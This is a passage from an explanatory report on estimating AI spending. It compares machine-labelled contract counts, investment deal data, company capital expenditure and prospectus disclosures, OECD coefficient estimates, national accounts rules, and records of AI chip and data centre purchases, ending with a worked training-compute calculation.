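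Models make more mistakes on the records that people find hard. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) used language models to categorize passages of privacy policies that legally trained readers had already categorized. The models were right on 81.3% of passages where all three readers had agreed and 57.7% where they had not. In AI spending, the hard cases are products that contain some AI, which can also be the most expensive.

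Labelling errors are especially harmful when an analyst compares groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By choosing among models and a few rephrased prompts, a researcher could make 94.4% of non-existent effects look statistically significant. Newer models probably do better, but even a model with high overall accuracy would bias a comparison of departments if it missed more AI in vaguely worded defence contracts than in civilian ones.

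### Combining machine labels with human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to use a model's labels without trusting them. The model labels every record, people read a random sample, and the analyst uses the sample to measure the model's average error and subtract it:

estimate = average machine label on unread records − average of (machine label − human label) on read records

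Suppose a model marks 4.3% of 100,000 unread contracts as AI. People read another 1,000 contracts chosen at random and find that the model wrongly marked 5 as AI and missed 2. It overcounted by a net 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 percentage points, so the corrected share is 4.0%, or 4,000 contracts.

The margin of error comes from how much the errors vary across the records people read, plus a smaller term for the unread ones:

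margin = 1.96 × √(variance of errors ÷ records read + variance of machine labels ÷ unread records)

Here the margin is about 0.53 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3,470 to 4,530 contracts. The estimate from the 1,000 human labels alone would also have been about 4%, but with a margin of 1.2 points, more than twice as wide. With a worse model that wrongly marked 20 of the 1,000 contracts and missed 10, the margin would have been about 1.1 points, only slightly narrower than with the human labels alone.

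A bad enough model can make the interval wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that the analyst calculates from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even when the machine labels are biased.

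The same arithmetic works if each label is a dollar amount, but a few huge contracts would make the errors vary widely, so people should read those in full first. The human sample has to be random, and the analyst should not use it to improve the prompt, because the model would then be more accurate on those records than on the rest. The method also depends on the human labels being correct. If both readers wrongly exclude predictive maintenance software, the interval will be narrow and centred on the wrong number.

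Corrections that give valid intervals make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested related corrections and found that they reduced false discoveries to the expected rate but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. For a claim that one ministry spends more on AI than another, they would favour human labels alone if the main worry is a false positive. With only 100 human labels, false discoveries fell to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

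### Judging someone else's total

- Does the publisher give a written definition that settles whether software with a minor AI feature counts, and for how much?
- Is the total made up of obligations, outlays or ceilings, and over exactly which months?
- Did people read a sample, and is precision given in money? If not, look up the ten largest records and recalculate the total without the doubtful ones.
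- How did the publisher look for missed records? Stanford HAI notes that its count of state AI laws includes only bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", which tells readers that the count is probably low but not by how much.
- Could someone rerun the count from the published search terms, or from the named model and its prompt?
- For a trend, did the publisher check recall separately in early and late years?
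- Does the conclusion hold at other plausible error rates? With precision between 0.5 and 0.7 and recall between 0.3 and 0.5, a published $7.2 billion could mean anything from $7.2 billion to $16.8 billion. A claim that spending exceeds $5 billion would hold across that range, but a claim that it exceeds $10 billion would not.

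## Company accounts, investment deals and national statistics

Analysts can often check a government total by reading a sample of the contracts behind it. They can rarely do this for private spending, because companies publish totals and seldom say how much went on AI. Estimates of private spending therefore rely on investment deals, company accounts or national statistics. Each measures something different, and adding them together counts some of the money more than once.

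### What investment deals measure

Corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, more than twice the 2024 figure. Private investment, such as venture capital, accounted for $344.7 billion, mergers and acquisitions for $214.4 billion, and minority stakes and public share offerings for the other $22.6 billion. The American figure of $285.9 billion covers only private investment in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

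None of these totals measures spending on AI. When one company buys another, the price goes to the previous owners, so more than a third of the worldwide total may not have funded any AI work. The totals also leave out what large companies spend on AI from their own revenue, such as Google's spending on its Gemini models.

New money raised by a start-up can sit unspent for years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic has spent far more than the $10 billion difference, but its customers' payments covered most of its spending. Deal totals therefore overstate what such a company has spent from its investors' money and miss what it spends from its revenue.

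Stanford HAI gets its deal data from Quid, an analytics company. Earlier editions of the AI Index describe a keyword search of companies' business descriptions and websites, but the 2026 chapter gives no rule for which companies count as AI companies. Once a company is in the dataset, all of its funding counts. Companies working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion in 2025, or 42% of private investment. The private investment total also includes $14.6 billion for the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet), $10.6 billion for pharmaceuticals and $3.1 billion for quantum computing. Some of that money surely paid for laboratory work and hardware that have little to do with AI.

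A few very large deals have a big effect on the total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round makes up 14% of the American figure if Quid counted it in full. Of the 5,505 deals, 324 had no disclosed amount. Stanford HAI's average deal size of $66.5 million matches the total only if those deals are left out, so they add nothing to the total.

### Exaggerated AI claims

Investors pay more for AI companies, so companies have a reason to describe themselves that way. In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups known as AI companies and, for about 40% of them, found no evidence that AI was material to the business. In many cases someone other than the company had applied the label.

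American regulators have brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI, often called "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that Nate's "AI" was largely a team of contract workers in the Philippines who completed customers' purchases by hand.

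These cases involve too little money to change a total of hundreds of billions. They also cover only false statements, so a company that truthfully advertises a minor AI feature can still have all of its funding counted.

Exaggeration probably distorts the number of AI companies much more than the amount invested. In 2025, 81% of the deals that Stanford HAI lists were for less than $50 million. If those deals averaged $10 million (an illustrative figure), they would total about $45 billion, and removing 40% of that would lower total private investment by only 5%. But the count of 3,499 newly funded AI companies could fall by a third or more.

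### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, includes much of the private money that investment deals don't include. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders among American technology companies spent about $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fortune's quarterly figures for Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, match Fitzgerald's (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

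| Company | July to September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4bn | $195bn to $205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135bn to $145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | $720bn to $740bn |

Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so it reported the $45.2 billion as first-quarter spending. An analyst who compared every company's "first quarter" would be comparing different months. Stanford HAI says Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. This looks wrong, because Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that Google spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of that year, an annual rate of less than $100 billion.

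Accounting rules require companies to report results by line of business, and AI is part of many of them. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the company's quarterly spending (Fitzgerald's article gives 73%, which doesn't match its own figures). The rest went to other parts of the company, which also runs warehouses and a delivery network. The cloud division's spending combines AI with ordinary computing.

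An analyst can roughly estimate AI spending by counting all growth since an earlier year as AI. Fitzgerald's numbers put the four companies' spending at about $250 billion in 2024. If everything except AI had stayed flat since then, AI would account for at least $470 billion of the $720 billion total for 2026, or about 65%. This method leaves out the AI spending already in the 2024 figure and wrongly counts any new warehouses, but it is still better than treating the whole 2026 total as AI spending.

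Cloud companies' accounts rarely separate spending on AI research from spending on running models for customers. The distinction matters to forecasters because research spending pays for future models, while the cost of running models reflects how much people use existing ones. Stanford HAI, using estimates from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 computing costs at $8.3 billion for research and $8.0 billion for running models. Google's and Microsoft's published accounts don't include enough detail to calculate the same split.

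Capital expenditure also misses some AI spending and moves some of it to other years or companies:

- Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Its partners will pay for the other 80%, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.
- Google builds chips for sale as well as for its own use. The chips it plans to sell are inventory and do not count as capital expenditure.
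- Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. This suggests that its figure includes capacity it leases from them. If a supplier also reports the cost of building that capacity, a sum across both companies counts it twice.
- Google had also promised $924 billion in future purchases by the end of September. Like a government's obligations, these promises may turn into payments over many years, and an analyst should not add them to what Google has already spent.

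Adding a company's capital expenditure to its operating costs also counts some spending twice. Google spreads the cost of servers over six years and of data centres over seven to 40 years. Suppose a company spends $50 billion, with 65% on servers and 35% on buildings that last 20 years. Its accounts show the full $50 billion as capital expenditure when it pays, and then show the same money again as depreciation within operating costs, at about $6.3 billion a year for the first six years.

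### What AI developers disclose

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate AI developers' spending from leaks and press reports. That changed on 26 October, when Anthropic released its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that US companies must publish before selling shares to the public. The company had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and compute and infrastructure cost 55% of that (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). That comes to about $9 billion in six months, more than the $6.8 billion that Stanford HAI gives for all of 2025. In the second quarter, revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

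Over the same six months, Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million, about 5% of its computing costs. An estimate based on capital expenditure would miss most of the spending of one of the world's largest buyers of AI computing, because Anthropic rents nearly all of its capacity from companies that own the chips. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some chips itself. Those purchases would raise its capital expenditure even if it used no more computing than it would have rented.

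Anthropic's net loss is also a poor measure of its spending. The company lost $80 billion in the first half of the year under standard accounting rules, but most of that came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that change and a few other items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

Readers of the prospectus also disagree about how much computing Anthropic has agreed to buy:

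- $518 billion, in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), which appeared in September, before the public filing
- up to $567 billion, in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026)
- $630 billion, in Tully's article, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion
- roughly $800 billion, in Mowshowitz's

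The $441 billion is the closest match to a government's obligations because Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Even this figure is a poor measure of current spending, since Anthropic would need almost 25 years to spend it at the pace of the first half of 2026.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. The company had submitted a confidential draft prospectus by June, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which now expects it to list in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft. Half would be $17 billion, near the $16.3 billion that Stanford HAI gives for OpenAI's computing. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck, because OpenAI also pays other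 computing suppliers, and its payments to Microsoft have included a share of its revenue.

A supplier's filings can also reveal what a buyer spends, even when the buyer publishes nothing. SpaceX's prospectus revealed a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an article by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies.

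### Counting the same money three times

In the earlier example of an investor, an AI developer and a cloud company, the flow of money becomes circular when the investor also sells the chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer in 2025. The developer agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from a cloud company in 2026. To prepare, the cloud company spends $7 billion in 2025 on chips from the same chip maker.

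| Record | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deal database: investment in the lab | 2025 | $10bn |
| Cloud company's accounts: capital expenditure | 2025 | $7bn |
| Lab's accounts: computing costs | 2026 | $10bn |

Each record is accurate, but together they add up to $27 billion. Adding the chip maker's $7 billion of sales would bring the total to $34 billion. An estimate of the computing capacity the companies built should use $7 billion, while an estimate of what the lab's work cost should use $10 billion. The chip maker's net spending is only $3 billion, because $7 billion came back to it as sales.

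Zinner notes that some of the companies that supply Anthropic are also its shareholders and lenders. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips. In April 2026 Amazon, another supplier, committed a further $25 billion and paid $5 billion of it upfront, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. A deal database could record either $5 billion or $25 billion for 2026.

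The overlap was still fairly small in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing that year. Even if investors had paid for all of it, only 8% of US private AI investment would have reached cloud companies through these two labs. That share could grow quickly as contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars take effect.

### The OECD and Commission estimate

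Government statisticians measure investment across the whole economy, so some estimators start from those totals and work out what share is AI. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission used this approach to estimate AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, with €188 billion from the private sector and €69 billion from the public sector.

The OECD took ten types of spending, such as software and research, and multiplied each by an AI share coefficient, an estimate of the percentage spent on AI. Few companies publish that percentage, so the OECD based the coefficients on patents, academic publications and university courses. The table groups the ten types by coefficient. ICT stands for information and communications technology.

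| Type of spending | AI share coefficient | Average across EU countries | AI investment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | AI specialists as a share of ICT specialists | 15.6% | €101.3bn |
| Hardware, software and telecoms equipment | AI patents as a share of ICT patents | 27.9% | €95.4bn |
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents (3.1%) and publications (14.0%) | 8.6% | €33.4bn |
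| Branding, design, organisation and staff training | AI's share of patents | 3.1% | €26.6bn |
| Pay of university teachers | AI's share of degree programmes | 0.4% | €0.3bn |

The method assumes that companies buy AI in the same proportion as suppliers offer it, and that patents show what suppliers offer. If 15% of software patents involve AI, it counts 15% of software spending as AI spending. This treats a word processor with an AI feature much like a system built entirely around AI.

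The coefficient for ICT specialists is also indirect, because the OECD had no count of AI specialists by country and instead used the number of university places on courses with AI content in 2020–21. About €48 billion of the €69 billion in public AI investment is pay for public-sector ICT specialists. The public figure is therefore mostly a share of government IT salaries and is a poor measure of how much AI governments buy.

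Patent shares can give strange results in small countries. Lithuania's ratio of AI patents to ICT patents is 133.3%, which is possible because the OECD defines the two groups separately. The estimate therefore puts Lithuania's investment in AI software at €1.74 billion, more than its total software budget of about €1.3 billion. The ratio could come from as few as four AI patents and three ICT patents, in which case one more AI patent would have raised the estimate by a quarter.

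Romania, by contrast, had no AI patents in the data, so the OECD attributes no AI software or hardware to it, even though it counts 57% of the country's ICT specialists as AI specialists. When the OECD replaced some patent shares with averages of several indicators, Romania's total rose by 77%. The EU total fell by only 6%, because errors in different countries partly cancelled out.

### Testing the coefficients

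The OECD's range of €220 billion to €294 billion is too narrow. To build it, the OECD raised and lowered each coefficient by a percentage equal to that coefficient's standard deviation across countries. For AI's share of patents, which averages 3.1%, the standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points, but the OECD moved the average by only 2.4% of itself, to roughly 3.0% or 3.2%.

Changing the method used to identify AI patents has a much larger effect. Hötte and colleagues' four methods put AI's share of US patents granted in 2019 anywhere from 3% to 17%. For a country that spends €100 billion on research, multiplying by the patent share gives €3 billion of AI research with the narrowest method and €17 billion with the broadest. Averaging each patent share with a publication share of 14%, as the OECD does for research, narrows the range to between €8.5 billion and €15.5 billion. The range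 narrows partly because the publication share is held fixed, and that share could be wrong too.

The OECD's published figure of €33.4 billion for AI research spending in the EU is the midpoint of two estimates that differ fivefold. The OECD's national coefficients imply about €11 billion using patents alone and €56 billion using publications alone.

Coefficients can also create false trends. The OECD's estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The OECD attributes the fall largely to a drop in AI's share of patents, so companies may have been buying more AI while the estimate went down.

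An earlier estimate for the European Commission shows how much the coefficients matter. Dalla Benetta's report put AI investment in the EU at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020, and it also included skills, data and organisational capital. The OECD's figure for 2023 is at least 16 times as high. Growth cannot explain the gap, because the OECD's series already has AI data and equipment alone at about €20 billion in 2015. The earlier estimate is below the Commission's target of €20 billion a year, while the OECD's 2023 figure is nearly 13 times that target.

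The OECD describes its results as broad estimates and publishes every coefficient, so users can replace the ones they doubt. The figures are more useful for comparing large economies than for determining how much each one invests. The OECD puts American investment in AI research, data and equipment at €314 billion in 2023, compared with €129 billion for the EU. A different patent method might change both figures in the same direction, though differences in patent law could still affect the ratio between them.

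### Asking companies directly

Statistical offices can avoid using coefficients by asking companies what they spend. The US Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts with the National Science Foundation, asks companies how much of their research spending goes to AI. The answers can include secret projects that never produce a patent, and the law keeps each company's response confidential.

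The respondent still has to decide how much of a project to count when only part of it involves AI. The survey covers only research, so it leaves out spending such as a hospital's subscription to an AI transcription service. Results usually appear a year or more after the spending, which is a long delay when the largest companies' capital expenditure is growing by 84% a year.

Most official surveys on AI measure whether companies use it, not what they pay for it. Survey results also depend heavily on who responds and how the question is worded. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI cites, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, which covers many small firms, put the share at roughly 10% that autumn. Calculating total spending from either figure would require data on how much each user pays.

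### AI in the national accounts

The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts in March 2025. It is the first version of these accounting rules to recognise AI as an asset. It defines an AI system as a computer program "emulating human recognition, reasoning, and communication". Countries will report AI systems as a separate line within software.

Statisticians will value the AI systems that companies build for themselves by adding up the production costs. The OECD expects this method to give conservative figures, because a successful model can be worth much more than it cost to make. The rules classify the cost of producing training datasets under data and treat regular payments for data services as running costs.

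The new line will not cover all AI spending. Chips will still count as computer hardware, and a bank's monthly fee for using an AI model will usually count as a running cost. Most of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic's customers paid in the first half of 2026 would therefore not appear as AI investment in any country.

Adding the AI line to computer hardware would also bring back some double counting. If a lab trains a model on rented chips, the rent is part of the model's cost, and the chips are already in the hardware total. National accountants accept this because they measure gross investment, and they subtract the rent when they calculate GDP. Anyone estimating how much money went into AI has to make a similar correction.

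The OECD expects the first national estimates under the new rules by 2029 or 2030, though some countries may publish trial figures sooner.

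## Records of AI chip and data centre purchases

Researchers can estimate AI spending by counting the AI machines that companies and governments have bought, without waiting for the new national accounts. A rack of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chips in 2023 and 2024, is AI hardware even if the budget lists it as "Major Equipment". Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design most of the world's AI chips, and large data centres need so much power and cooling that they appear in permit files and satellite images.

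Chips are still hard to track once they leave the factory. Defense One (2022) quotes CSET researchers who note that "chips in transit do not carry an easily observable signature". Most estimates therefore count either chip makers' sales or the large machines that buyers built. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how complete a list of machines is.

### Searching for AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) looked for AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems on one campus with chips suited to training large AI models and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time they started work. The threshold rises with the leading system's performance. It was below 1,000 H100s until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a university cluster with 1,500 H100s would have counted if it had started work in July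 2024 but not in March 2025.

The team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" over successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and searched country by country for each year. It used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of machines mentioned on more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the roughly 2,500 resulting candidates by hand. It added systems from the Top500 (a voluntary ranking of supercomputers), from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models and from searches by two Chinese-language analysts. The team did not publish its method for finding Chinese machines, because some Chinese web pages were redacted or replaced with malware after public reports cited them.

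The full file has 825 entries. The team excluded 99, mostly because they were too small, which left 726, including 501 from 2019 or later. For the analysis, it also dropped possible duplicates, doubtful reports, systems that might span several sites and 113 planned systems, which left 470 machines. The "500 AI supercomputers" in the paper's summary is the count before these removals.

The total of 830,000 H100s covers only confirmed operating systems. Including planned machines would have added 920,000, so an analyst who treated announcements as purchases would have more than doubled the total.

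The computing performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, about half from using more chips and half from faster ones, while hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. The largest machine in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025.

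### How much the search found

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared it with outside estimates of chip production, company purchases and China's total computing power, all of which are uncertain themselves. Coverage varies widely by chip:

| Chip | Estimated production by early 2025 | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
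| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5m to 4.5m | 830,000 | 20% to 37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5m to 3m | 234,000 | 8% to 16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPU | more than 4m | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, made for China | more than 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 1m | none | 0% |

The percentages are the paper's own. The H100 row looks slightly high, because 830,000 chips is 18% to 33% of the production range.

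Google's own chips, called TPUs, are the largest gap in these records. Nvidia and AMD gain from publicity about their customers' machines, so many of those machines appear in press releases. Google used its TPUs in its own data centres and had little reason to publicise more than a few of them.

Coverage is just as uneven across buyers. The dataset includes 43% of the H100s that Meta reported owning, 14% to 25% of Microsoft's, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. For Amazon's cloud division, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another, probably because Amazon announced a 20,000-chip cluster in 2023 without saying whether it was on one campus. Pilz and colleagues chose not to compare companies or chip types, and other users of the data should be equally careful.

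Country comparisons are more reliable. The dataset covers 10% to 20% of Chinese capacity in every year from 2020 to 2024, based on the market research firm IDC's estimates of China's total computing power. The United States has about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%, a fivefold lead. If the dataset covered 20% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity, the United States would still lead 2.5-fold, and with the rates reversed it would lead tenfold.

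The size of the lead also depends on the unit. AI chips can work with 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, with 8-bit ones. The lead is fivefold in 16-bit operations but nearly eightfold, at 850,000 to 110,000, in H100 equivalents, which the paper bases on the least precise format each chip supports.

The dataset's coverage is best for machines used to train well-known models. It includes a confirmed or plausible machine for 12 of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. Three of the 12 are included only because the developer described the training run, and three more are likely but unconfirmed matches. The researchers found the other six independently and matched them with more confidence. The dataset has no machine for GPT-4o or for any of the three Claude models among the 25.

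### Working back from what chip makers sold

Epoch AI has since built datasets that track chips from the sellers' side, which helps count the chips that buyers don't announce. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each company.

AMD reports revenue for its data centre division without separating AI chips from ordinary processors, but it disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion of the division's $12.6 billion in 2024. Its main AI chip that year sold for an estimated $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion of revenue would represent between 67,000 and 100,000 chips.

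Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2024. Broadcom says that 65% to 70% of its AI revenue comes from custom chips. You et al. estimate how much of the custom chip revenue came from Google, then divide that amount by an estimated price per TPU to estimate how many TPUs Google bought.

Amazon's chips are harder to count because few outside sources cover them. The estimate by You and colleagues starts from two data centres that hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. They judged from several pieces of indirect evidence that this was about half of the total, which they put at 2 million to 3 million by the end of 2025. For Huawei, they relied on outside estimates of 2025 production, which range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

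Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales of different chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least certain for Amazon.

Spending on chips can be a poor measure of the computing capacity bought. A Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has about two-thirds of the rated speed of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000. The 1.3 million chips in the two data centres therefore cost about $5 billion, while the same capacity in H100s would have cost at least $17 billion. An estimator who used chip spending to rank companies by computing capacity would place Amazon too low.

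### Power permits and satellite images

Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of individual data centres. Its analysts learn of a site from news reports, company statements or earlier research, then buy satellite images of it. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Images taken months apart show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

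Analysts can estimate how much power a data centre's computers can use from its cooling equipment. An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. If each H100 chip needs about 1,500 watts, including its share of the servers and network, a building with 150 megawatts for computers could run 100,000 of them. When the type of chip is unknown, the analysts infer it from the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier.

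Local permits can show planned data centre construction. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre usually needs an air quality permit, and the application may state the size of the generators, the owner and the number of buildings planned. But a permit would not show later changes, such as Microsoft's pause of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Epoch AI expects its power estimate for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misreading an image can produce a larger error. In an early analysis of the Wisconsin site, mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI's model can't estimate its power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale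 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis sells access to a similar model.

Epoch AI calculates the dollar figures in this dataset by assuming that every data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, whichever chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts, 81,000 H100 equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, which is its power multiplied by the standard rate. Colossus 2, the largest site by computing capacity, has about 2.5 times as many H100 equivalents per megawatt, but the same cost per megawatt is applied to it. The estimate therefore can't show whether Huawei's hardware cost more or less than an American company's.

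Coverage of AI data centres has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced 13 American sites in November 2025. Epoch AI estimated that they accounted for 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to a 404 Media article reposted on the social site Poliverso. By September 2026 the project covered 44% of capacity at 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists the updates), and on 3 December the estimate was 46%. The 90% range for the December estimate is 30% to 79%, so coverage could have grown anywhere from twofold to fivefold in a year.

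Epoch AI reached this coverage with far fewer entries than Pilz and colleagues had, because it looked for the largest sites first. In November 2026 its 96 sites had a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Sites below 100 megawatts could still account for a lot of missing capacity. The older kind of list may be more useful for government purchases, since governments tend to announce their machines and often build smaller ones. Epoch AI updated its own list of more than 500 clusters in March 2026.

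The 46% also depends on the sales estimates, because Epoch AI calculates it as a share of the chips sold. For Amazon, the estimate by You and colleagues derives total chips from the two large data centres by assuming that they hold half of them. Dividing the chips in those data centres by that total therefore mostly reproduces the assumption.

### Military tenders and trade records

Tenders, or published requests for bids, can list chips that no company would announce. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, from 2022, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel. The seven suppliers were intermediaries, and none was on an American export control list.

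The count of 97 chips is probably a minimum. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* reports that only 11 of the 24 contracts stated a quantity, and that the Chinese military also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020. CSET could not tell whether the suppliers delivered the chips. CSET also notes that the military often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, and military tenders would not record the chips in those systems as chip purchases.

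The study is good evidence that the Chinese military could obtain American chips through intermediaries, but very weak evidence of how many it had. It found no orders for high-end Chinese-designed AI chips. But even if the 24 contracts had been a random sample, which public contracts are not, the true share for Chinese chips could have been as high as 12%. Later searches for export-controlled chips were also difficult because the chips are often part of large orders covering many products (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026), and a search of contract titles would miss them.

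Customs records help show the route hardware takes. In work for the New York Times, C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined trade records with more than 100,000 procurement documents. It identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips and that also sent out similar hardware.

National trade totals are much less useful, because customs codes group AI servers with other computers and imports include goods later shipped elsewhere. Epoch AI counts about 157,000 chips allegedly diverted to China, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. That is about half of what You and colleagues estimate Huawei produced in 2025. A count based on recorded sales would place the diverted chips in other countries. Two of the alleged cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips, so the total could change a lot if either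 is wrong.

### From a purchase to training compute

Forecasters often want to know what a purchase could train. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and an analyst can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 1,000 of them average 35% of that rate for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million operations, or about 2.7 × 10^24.

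A purchase record may give only the price, so the analyst first has to estimate the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues multiply the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers and by 0.85 for a typical bulk discount. At an illustrative $25,000 a chip, 1,000 H100s would cost about $43 million with these adjustments. Dividing $43 million by the chip price alone would give about 1,700 chips, 70% too many.

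Discounts add to the error. One report put the discount on the chips in Summit, a US government supercomputer, at close to 50%, and at that rate the same $43 million would buy about 1,700 chips. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time, and estimating the number of chips from the amount spent involves a similar error.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

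| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Training compute (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips used for this one run | 100% | 10% to 100% | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips, estimated from the price | 1,000 | 333 to 3,000 | 0.9 to 8.2 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 30 to 180 days | 0.9 to 5.4 |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 35% | 20% to 50% | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| Speed per chip, in operations a second | 10^15 (16-bit) | 10^15 to 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 2.7 to 5.4 |

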